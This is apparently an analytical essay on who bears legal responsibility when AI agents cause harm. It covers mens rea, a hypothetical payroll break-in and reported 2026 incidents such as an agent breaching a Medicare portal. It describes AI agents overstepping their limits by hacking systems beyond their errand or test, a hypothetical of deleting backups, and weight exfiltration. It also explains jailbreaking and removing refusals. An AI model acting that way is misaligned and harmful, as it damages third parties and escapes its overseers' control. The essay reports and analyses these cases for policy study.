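# Who answers for AI harm: human offenders in misuse and the responsibility gap in misalignment

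## Misuse, misalignment and how the law assigns blame

Liability law determines who must answer for the harm an AI system causes. The legal magazine Solicitors Journal explains that in most jurisdictions only a legal person (a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises) can owe duties, be sued or pay damages, so responsibility has to fall on a person or organisation connected to the system. Assigning it has become harder with AI agents, which pursue goals by taking actions themselves, such as running code or using websites, often with little human oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists assigning liability for agents' harms among the open challenges for policymakers.

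A person who sends an AI agent to steal is an offender in the ordinary sense, because they did the wrongful act with the state of mind that the law requires. When an agent does something nobody asked for, there may be no guilty person. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a case in which harm seems to call for blame or punishment but no one fairly qualifies for it. The gap raises the questions of what goes unaddressed when there is no offender and which changes to liability law would address it. In a civil suit, however, a guilty human can shield the company that built the system, whereas an agent acting on nobody's orders leaves that company as the nearest defendant.

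### Misuse, misalignment and malfunction

Misuse occurs when a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the distinguishing feature of misuse is that the danger comes from the person's intent, even when the technology works exactly as designed.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals or means that its developer, operator and user did not want. The means matter a good deal for crime, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes systems that pursue the correct end in bad ways. The same paper treats misuse as presupposing a kind of alignment, since the system faithfully serves a bad user. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) goes further and argues that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A perfectly obedient agent would never break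 into anything on its own initiative, but it would be very useful to a burglar.

An ordinary malfunction is a failure to work as intended, as when an agent pays the wrong employee because two records carry the same name. Bengio and colleagues use "malfunction" more broadly, to include misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes ordinary malfunctions, which it calls mistakes, from misalignment by whether the system "knew" it was causing harm. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. It defines misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent.

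Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a different sense from the legal one. They count a system as knowing whenever the reason for the harmful output lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it, even if it could never put that reason into words. A learned bias against some loan applicants meets this test, but a joke about death that reaches a user at a funeral does not if nobody told the system about the funeral. The test is sensible for engineers choosing a remedy, but it does not establish whether the system has a guilty mind.

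In both misalignment and malfunction, no human wanted the result, and that is what matters most for blame. The reason to distinguish them is that a misaligned agent's conduct can look like a crime. People who hear that software paid the wrong person think of a bug, but if they hear that it got around a password and moved the money out, they think of a thief and want to know who it was.

Three parties are closest to the system. The developer is the company that trains it, the operator is the person or company that sets an agent running, and the user is the person who gives it instructions. One party can fill two of these roles. A freelancer who runs an agent on her own laptop is both operator and user. When a developer tests its own agent, it is also the operator, and there may be no user. The EU's AI Act, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes, assigns duties to "providers" and "deployers",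 which correspond roughly to developers and operators.

Writers also differ on whose wishes count. Shah and colleagues measure both misuse and misalignment against the developer's intent, while Bengio and colleagues allow the standard to be the wishes of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The narrow reading of misalignment, in which none of the three parties wanted what happened, is the useful one for assigning blame, because if any of them did want it, a court can examine that person's intentions.

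### What makes something a crime

A crime generally consists of a forbidden act and a "mental element" sufficient to warrant punishment, according to *Mens Rea*, a report for the US Congress (Foster, 2021). Lawyers call this mental element mens rea, or "guilty mind".

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, an influential template for criminal statutes, requires that a person's guilt rest on their own voluntary act or on their failure to do something they were physically able to do. It defines an act as a bodily movement. A failure to act counts only if the statute defining the offence says so or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. Typing an instruction to an AI agent is plainly a voluntary act, but failing to stop an agent is a crime only if the person had a duty to stop it.

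The mental element comes in four grades, running from the most blameworthy to the least. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates them with a customer and a drinking glass at a crowded rooftop restaurant:

- Purpose: the person's conscious aim is to bring about the result. The customer throws the glass at a rival team's fan, hoping to hit him.
- Knowledge: the person is practically certain of the result without aiming at it. The customer drops the glass over a crowd, sure that it will hit someone but not out to hit anyone.
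- Recklessness: the person consciously takes a substantial and unjustified risk. The customer stands the glass on the ledge, aware that somebody may well knock it onto the people below.
- Negligence: the person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The customer stands the glass on the same ledge without a thought.

Someone below gets hit every time. What changes is the state of the customer's mind, and with it how much punishment the customer deserves.

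Where a statute specifies no mental state, the Model Penal Code makes recklessness the minimum. Negligence is enough only where the law says so, and it must be a gross departure from reasonable care. The Code is binding only where a legislature adopts it, but some jurisdictions have enacted the same four levels of culpability. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, for example, includes all four, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely". Federal criminal law has no uniform definitions of mental states, according to the Congressional Research Service, and federal courts sometimes turn to the Code for guidance. Federal law also includes a limited class of strict liability offences, for which the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. These mostly concern things like explosives and toxic substances, whose dangers put people on notice that regulation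 is likely.

### Punishment and compensation

In a criminal case, a prosecutor acts for the state, must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue and a court can order a remedy, usually money. UCLA Law's *Torts Overview Slides 2023* puts the claimant's burden of proof at anything over 50 per cent. One event can lead to both kinds of case. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a law-school casebook, gives the example of a driver who injures someone and may be guilty of a crime and also, in a separate action, owe damages for negligence.

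Some torts are intentional, like theft or assault. Negligence is the tort that matters most for accidents. In civil law, it means failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would take. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and foreseeably caused her loss as a result. She doesn't have to show a gross departure from reasonable care, so civil negligence is easier to establish than criminal negligence.

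Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm caused, however careful they were. The Solicitors Journal gives the example of animals. The keeper of a domesticated animal typically pays only if they were at fault or knew it was dangerous, but the keeper of a wild animal may be strictly liable because they brought an inherently unpredictable risk into the community. In the EU, makers of defective products are also strictly liable.

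A civil claim can succeed against someone with no guilty mind. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English lawyers and academics, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement that covers only harms nobody caused deliberately. *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), by the London law firm Enyo Law, summarises the statement's central conclusion as being that English law is flexible enough to cope. That conclusion is about compensation and leaves open whether anyone deserves punishment.

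### The payroll break-in

Suppose that an AI agent takes money from a firm's payroll system. The story can run in three ways.

In version A, a user orders the theft by telling the agent to get into the payroll system and send the money to an account he controls. The agent does so. The user acted voluntarily and with purpose, the most culpable mental state, so there is a human offender even if police never find him. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, treats such a user as the most straightforward case because the AI's help leaves the analysis of his guilt essentially unchanged, just as a human accomplice's help would.

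In version B, the user works for a supplier and gives the agent a lawful task, which is to collect an overdue invoice from the firm. The firm's accounts department does not reply, so the agent breaks into the payroll system and pays the invoice from there. Collecting the debt was legitimate, but the break-in would have been a crime if a person had chosen to do it. The user did not want a break-in, and she was not reckless unless she saw a substantial risk of one and went ahead anyway. At most she was careless, which is not enough for criminal liability under the Model Penal Code's default rule. The operator and the developer can make much the same defense, and they are one step further removed from the break-in.

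In version C there is no user. A developer is testing its agent's hacking skills on a fictional company, and the agent gets into a real firm's payroll system and takes the money. Several developers disclosed real break-ins by test agents in 2026. The testers wanted the agent to break into the fictional company, not a real one. Under the Model Penal Code, a mistake of fact is a defence when it negates the mental state that the offence requires, so testers who honestly believed the target was a simulation had no purpose to steal from anyone. They might still have been reckless about which systems the agent could reach.

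The firm loses the same money in all three versions, but only version A has an obvious offender. In B and C, a prosecutor could still identify one by proving that someone consciously took the risk, but may instead find several people who each behaved more or less reasonably. Just Security describes that outcome as real victims and real damage with "no obvious person to punish". A civil claim is easier to bring because the firm can sue for negligence in B and C without proving intent, and the developer in version C is probably easier to find than the thief in version A.

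### Cases that blur the line

Many cases fall between the versions. Suppose the supplier's employee in version B carelessly switches off the approval prompts, tells the agent to get the invoice paid whatever it takes, and goes to lunch. Some writers would call this misuse. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) uses the word for accidents as well as malice, and quotes a draft of the EU AI Act on "reasonably foreseeable misuse". On the narrower definition it is not misuse, because she intended no wrong. Her blame then depends largely on her state of mind. If "whatever it takes" meant "break in if you have to", her case is the same as version A, since the Model Penal Code generally treats a conditional purpose as a purpose. She looks reckless if she had watched the agent force its way into systems before, and negligent if she simply did not think. In a civil case,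 Frankfurt Kurnit expect courts to ask how much authority she had delegated, whether through explicit settings or by repeatedly letting the agent do such things without stepping in.

The careless human can end up as the only offender. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company or its engineers. Just Security recounts that they charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streamed television show and later pleaded guilty. The charge was well founded, because watching the road was the driver's job. But the person nearest the machine is easy to blame and may have had little to do with how it behaved.

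A user who removes safeguards poses a different problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can bypass the refusals with specially written prompts, which is called jailbreaking. Users who have the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) can also remove the refusals by training it further. Someone who does either in order to steal from a payroll is committing misuse, which Shah and colleagues define to include modifying a system as well as instructing it. Other people do it because refusals annoy them. If one of them then gives the agent a lawful task and it breaks into a payroll system and steals money, nobody wanted the theft, but the user deliberately removed the safeguards. The natural accusation is recklessness, provided the user understood what the safeguards were for. A company that retrains a model may also take on the developer's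 role, because Bengio and colleagues count any organisation that adapts a model as a developer.

Criminals can also lose control of their agents. Suppose a thief tells an agent to skim $5,000, and it empties the payroll and deletes the firm's backups. The skimming is misuse, but the additional damage is misalignment because neither the thief nor anyone else wanted it. Shah and colleagues expect many real cases to mix the two, though in their example a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights. In the payroll case, the thief can be prosecuted, but he is not automatically liable for all of the damage. The Model Penal Code requires a culpable state of mind for each material element of an offence, so a charge over the backups would need its own proof, most likely that the thief consciously risked something of the kind. A jury might well infer that from his decision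 to use a capable agent in someone else's payroll system.

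## What governments can do with an identified offender, and without one

In version A of the payroll break-in, a user orders the theft, so the government has someone to act against. It can charge him, freeze his money or ask another country to extradite him, and the threat of these measures may deter other thieves. Some of these tools require much more than others.

| Tool | What it does | What it needs |
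|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | Puts a person or company on trial | A forbidden act, the state of mind that the offence requires, and evidence strong enough for a criminal court |
| Extradition | Brings a suspect back from abroad | A known location and a foreign government willing to cooperate |
| Sanctions | Cut a person off from money and travel | A name, and banks and businesses that obey the sanctioning country; no conviction |
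| Seizure | Takes the proceeds or tools of the crime | Property that investigators can trace and a court order can reach |
| Account ban | Shuts a user out of an AI service | An account to close; no name and no court |
| Threat of prison | Discourages future offenders | People who know about the threat, think they might get caught, and would mind |

An account ban is the easiest measure to impose. The company that runs the service can ban a customer without ever learning his real name, though he may return under another name the same day. A criminal charge is much harder to bring, because the prosecutor usually has to prove what the defendant was thinking.

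Most of this is of little use in versions B and C. Banning the user in version B would punish somebody who only asked the agent to collect a debt, and version C has no user. A prosecutor could charge the developer, since companies can commit crimes, but would still need to prove a guilty mind. Even if convicted, a company cannot go to prison.

### Prosecuting people who misuse AI

When a person intended the crime, prosecutors have been able to use existing law. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no background in IT, a suspended three-year sentence for creating malware with the help of AI chatbots. The court held him responsible even though the chatbots supplied skills he lacked.

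Identifying the person does not guarantee a conviction. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November instead of voting in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of every criminal charge in June 2025. The dispute was over what he had meant to do and whether the state's election offences covered it, and criminal courts exist to settle such questions.

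A White House executive order directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to access computers illegally or to further other crimes (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Associated Press). It cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking. The order plainly covers version A, but it is much less clear that it covers a developer whose test agent broke in unprompted, since the CFAA punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally.

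Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, made a similar distinction when he testified to Congress in September 2026. He said the bureau needed to go after people who create models to commit crimes, and that it could not punish people who had lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. Tucker notes that, by 24 September, the FBI had announced no investigation into any of the companies whose agents had broken into real systems.

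### The Medibank hack and the Medicare breach

Australia has had to respond to both kinds of case. In October 2022 hackers broke into the health insurer Medibank Private and took 9.7 million records containing names, dates of birth and medical information, according to iTnews' *Gov enacts cyber sanctions on Russian citizen over Medibank breach*. When Medibank did not pay the ransom they demanded, the hackers published data on the dark web. Insurance Journal reports that the data included details of terminated pregnancies and drug abuse.

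The hack was clearly a crime, but finding the criminal was slow. Insurance Journal credits the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence agency), the FBI, the US National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ with exposing Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian. Australia named and sanctioned him in January 2024, fifteen months after the hack. The Australian Government's *Cyber sanction in response to Medibank Private cyber attack* (2024) describes this as the first use of the country's cyber sanctions framework. SBS reported that Clare O'Neil, then the home affairs minister, told the hackers that "when we put our minds to it, we'll unveil who you are".

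The sanctions ban Ermakov from Australia and make it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to give him assets or deal with the assets he has. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber sanction imposed on Russian cybercriminal for 2022 Medibank Private compromise* (2024) states that this includes cryptocurrency wallets and ransomware payments. The sanctions work mostly by restricting other people's dealings with him. Ermakov can ignore them because Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, but they bind Australian banks and any future ransomware victim who wants to pay a gang that Ermakov belongs to. It is hard to say how much they have hurt him. The government evidently thought they were worthwhile, because it announced more over the same attack in February 2025 (*Further cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyberattack*, 2025).

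The Medicare breach began when OpenAI gave an internal agent a harmless task, researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information.

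In the terms of the payroll example, this is a mixture of versions B and C, because the agent had a lawful errand but the developer was running it internally. Disclosure took three months:

- 19 June 2026 (still 18 June in the United States): the agent breaches the portal.
- 12 August: by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
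- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.
- 11 September: agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms that the vulnerability exists.
- 19 September: nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.
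- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public.

According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese said the agent had accessed "both public and non-public files". He also said he had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company took "way too long" to report the access.

The Australian government looked for an offender. On the day of the announcement, Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Five days later, the government still meant to pursue charges if possible but had not determined who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). By 10 November, it was still unclear whether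 the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting, says OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

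Government agencies conducted the inquiry as a "rapid review". One of them was Services Australia, whose portal the agent had breached. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator with power to impose financial penalties. One recommendation was to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government published the recommendations but not the report, so outsiders cannot see what the agencies concluded about fault.

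The Medibank case was obviously a crime, but four intelligence and police agencies took fifteen months to name the culprit. In the Medicare case, an email named the responsible company, yet after seven weeks of public discussion about charges, no one had been found to charge. Sanctions would have been an odd response in any case, because OpenAI was cooperating. It apologised on 29 September, promised an Australian task force and offered to fund government work with credits from a $1 billion fund, and Albanese called it "constructive and open", according to The Queenslander.

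The comparison is imperfect because the harms were so unequal. Millions of Medibank customers lost control of their medical information, whereas Albanese described the direct implications of the Medicare breach as minor. If OpenAI's agent had leaked 9.7 million medical records, prosecutors would have been under far more pressure to find a reckless manager at the company, and they might have found one.

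### Offenders nobody catches

All this assumes that the authorities can find a human offender when there is one, and with computer crime they usually can't. Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) that about three in every thousand cyber incidents reported to the FBI's complaint centre led to an arrest. An offender may be anonymous, or live in a country that will not extradite him.

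The offender may also work for a foreign government. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts, told the victims and shared what it knew with the authorities. That probably disrupted the campaign, but a state-sponsored group can open new accounts or switch to a model that it runs on its own machines. China will not extradite hackers who work for it.

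For the firm with the empty payroll account, an uncaught thief may be worse than a misaligned agent, because the firm can't recover money from a thief it can't identify. The threat of prison is also weak if almost nobody goes to prison, so having a human offender helps less with prevention than it seems.

Governments still have some advantage when there is a human offender, because investigators can keep working on an unsolved theft for years, and a late success counts, as it did with Ermakov. More time would not have helped the Australian government in the same way, because it already knew whose agent had breached the portal. It could have looked for evidence that somebody at OpenAI had consciously taken the risk, but if nobody had, there was nothing more to find. Better policing or cooperation between countries can also raise a low arrest rate, but neither helps when there is no offender.

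### Incident reporting

Governments are now considering some tools that work whether or not anyone is guilty. The simplest is a duty to report incidents. The Australian review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", and Albanese's planned standards would require companies to notify the government quickly. In the United States, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June 2026, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

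California already has such a duty. SB 53, its law on frontier AI developers, took effect in January 2026 and requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovery. To cover acts with no human offender, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that "if the conduct had been committed by a human, would constitute" murder, assault, extortion or theft. But theft requires intent, and the definition leaves open what the hypothetical human intended. Presumably a regulator has to look at what the model did and suppose that a person had chosen to do it.

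New York's legislature used a broader version in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version covered a model's autonomous conduct that would, "if committed by a human", be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law, so California's wording better reflects how the two states now approach the problem.

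The thresholds matter more than the wording. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also counts some other events as critical safety incidents, mainly those in which a person dies or suffers bodily injury, or a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. The Medicare breach and any version of the payroll break-in would almost certainly have fallen outside all of these categories. To cover incidents of that size, a law needs a much lower threshold, closer to the Australian proposal, which mentions "agentic cyber incidents" without requiring a death.

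Even a strict reporting duty would have removed only part of the Medicare delay. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach until its review found it in August. If a 15-day deadline had started on 12 August, the government would have heard by 27 August, two weeks sooner than it did. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have heard by 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the eight weeks before the review found the breach, when nobody had noticed anything. The government also lost time, because the warning sat unread for a day and a half and then took another week to reach the prime minister's office, so a reporting duty would also need someone assigned to read the reports.

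### Shutdown orders, agent identification and promises

A government may also want to stop a system that is still doing damage. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to stop such a system. Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

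These companies would have to be able to halt a model, cut off its users and shut the system down. Depending on the severity of the threat, the department could order anything from throttling a model's capabilities to a complete shutdown, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency shutdown order up to $20 million a day. At that rate, the smallest company covered would lose a year's revenue from its models in 25 days. Larger developers could hold out for longer, but the penalty is big enough that most would probably comply before contesting the order.

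None of this depends on anyone's state of mind. An official would need to show that a system could cause catastrophic harm, regardless of whether a terrorist or a faulty training run was behind it. But the power would help only with an ongoing emergency that somebody has noticed. The Medicare agent broke in between about four and five in the morning, and OpenAI found out weeks later. In such cases, the bill's requirements to report incidents and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights, would be more useful than the switch.

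The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, also focuses on record-keeping. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for organisations that deploy agents, including a continuous, machine-readable inventory of every agent and tamper-proof logs of what each one does. Gottheimer said the aim was to help companies identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them".

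In version B of the payroll break-in, the firm could use good logs to find the supplier within hours and to learn whether the user had told the agent to break in. That would help greatly in deciding whether the case was misuse or misalignment. But thieves are unlikely to keep an inventory, and Axios notes that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Identification therefore works best on people with the least to hide. This is a serious weakness against crime, but it matters less for accidents because the operator is usually a legitimate business.

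The voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is the weakest of these tools. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which precedes a list of controls and audits that companies should adopt. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said the day after the signing that regulation could not rest on voluntary commitments and that there had to be some way to ensure they were not "empty declarations".

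He has a point, but a public promise can become legally enforceable in another way. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same Senate hearing that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could be one basis for holding AI companies accountable. The commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. If a company advertised audits it never carried out, the commission could make a similar case without proving that anyone wanted an agent to misbehave.

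### Punishing the company that hides an incident

A reporting duty can do something similar in criminal law. It legally obliges people who learn of an accident to report it, and they commit a wrong of their own if they lie about what happened, even though the duty cannot make the accident itself a crime.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, and fled. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Nobody at Cruise wanted that to happen, and it would have been hard to base a prosecution on the car's maneuver.

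Federal rules, however, required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and its report left out the dragging. In November 2024 the US Attorney's Office in San Francisco announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a criminal fine of $500,000. The company entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge if it keeps to the terms. It had already agreed to pay the safety regulator a separate $1.5 million penalty.

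The prosecutors needed to prove what people at the company knew and what they chose to tell the government, which emails and meeting notes can show. They did not have to prove what the car "intended", or that an engineer had foreseen the dragging. The punishment therefore covered only the false report and left open whether Cruise deserved any blame for how its car behaved.

OpenAI's conduct was milder, since it reported the Medicare breach itself and nobody has accused it of filing a false report. But if it had been required to report by a deadline, OpenAI would have had to explain the 29 days between its internal record and its email. Investigators could have asked who knew, when they knew, and why they waited.

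If the duty to report starts only when a company discovers an incident, the company can avoid it by not looking. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through billions of old runs, and a developer that hadn't done so would have had nothing to report. The Australian review seems to address part of this problem in its fourth recommendation, which is to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing rules that limit how agencies can use what a hacked company tells them, as Bot Mutiny describes. Such protections make disclosure less risky, but they do little to make a reluctant developer look for incidents. To do that, the law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting, and penalise companies that don't monitor.

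## The argument that autonomous machines leave a responsibility gap

After the Medicare breach, the Australian government knew whose agent had broken in but could find nobody to charge. Philosophers had expected such a case for two decades. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn would sometimes cause harm for which society could not fairly hold anyone responsible. His examples included lifts and robot dogs, and other writers have since applied the argument to weapons, cars and AI systems generally.

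### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias observes that responsibility for an ordinary machine follows control over it. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, usually in a manual, and whoever operates it as specified is responsible for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

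A learning machine fits this scheme badly because its behaviour depends partly on what it has encountered since it left the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that keeps adjusting itself to the building's traffic. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The lift is working as designed, since it learns by trial and error and will occasionally make mistakes. Its maker might even be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run. But the maker could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait, and Matthias concludes that the maker cannot justly be held responsible for it.

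In steps, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what brought it about.
2. The people who make and operate a learning machine can neither predict nor control its particular acts.
3. The machine cannot be responsible for those acts either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias spends most of the paper on the makers' loss of control, which he describes as gradual, and hardly argues for the claim about the machine. A programmer who writes every line of code can inspect and correct it, but someone who trains a neural network, which runs on learned weights rather than written rules, can only test it. If the network keeps learning while in use, earlier tests may already be out of date. And if it acts as an agent out of its maker's sight, the maker may not hear of a fault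 until much later, as happened with the Medicare breach.

He thought it unrealistic to expect people to give up such machines. Lawmakers and everyone else would therefore have to find a way to deal with the gap, though he did not propose one.

### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, drew a more drastic conclusion in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted revenge for robots lost in battle. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be put on trial.

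Sparrow begins with the programmers. They are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. And a machine that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

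The officer who sent the aircraft looks like a better candidate, since armies already hold officers responsible when a shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unreliable, but not for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or giving it electric shocks would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would defeat the purpose of building it.

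Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. That requirement comes from the ethics of war, and few people would say that a supplier may use software to chase invoices only if someone can be blamed for every possible mishap. The process of elimination applies more easily to the payroll break-in, where the candidates for responsibility are the developer, the user and the agent.

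One objection is that a machine with enough of a mind to relieve the officer of responsibility should be able to bear that responsibility itself. Sparrow replies by comparing such machines to child soldiers. Child soldiers make real choices, so their commanders do not fully control them, but they don't understand the moral weight of those choices well enough to deserve punishment. He expects robots to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future.

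The reply explains how there might be no one fully responsible for a killing, but it also gives his critics an argument. An officer who sends children into battle has done something terrible whatever the children then do, and international law makes it a war crime to recruit anyone under fifteen. If robots are like child soldiers, an officer may likewise be guilty of sending them into battle.

### What exactly is missing

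"Responsibility" has several meanings, and an event can leave a gap in one kind of responsibility but not in others. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) adds a retribution gap and separates it from a gap in compensation. The table applies all six to the payroll break-in, with some invented details.

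| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the payroll break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | Nobody wanted the break-in or could reasonably have prevented it |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their part in what happened to the people it affected | The user cannot tell the firm why her agent broke in |
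| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public body's conduct to citizens | A government department ran the agent, and the contractor that built it won't disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | People who regard preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | Each team at the developer assumed that another had checked what the agent could reach |
| Retribution | Someone who deserves the punishment that people want to impose | The firm's unpaid staff demand a culprit, and nobody fits |
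| Compensation | Someone who has to pay for the loss | The firm has no successful claim against anyone |

Matthias and Sparrow were mostly concerned with culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that culpability gaps are older than AI, because large organisations have long produced harm to which many people each contributed only a little. This is known as the problem of many hands. They also doubt that a system has to learn in order to create a gap. A system that no longer changes can still surprise its makers if they don't understand how it works, or if different companies built its parts.

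The remedies differ too. Better tools for explaining an AI system's decisions would help the user in version B give the firm an account of what happened. They would do less to establish culpability, because an explanation given after the theft doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen it.

Danaher's retribution gap depends on human psychology as well as morality. He cites evidence that people in all societies punish, even when it leaves them worse off, and that they try to fit the punishment to the offender's guilt. Some people say they favour deterrence but still punish retributively. As robots take on more work, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. But Danaher holds that retribution requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Robots aren't capable of these, and their makers often won't have been guilty of them.

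A strict believer in retribution could answer that there is no problem, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this. The gap he describes is between people's desire to punish someone and the lack of anyone who deserves it, and he worries about how they will try to close it. They may pick a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and punish people themselves. He also sees an opportunity for those who dislike retribution, because a run of harms with no culprit might make the public more willing to think about prevention instead.

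### How much a developer has to foresee

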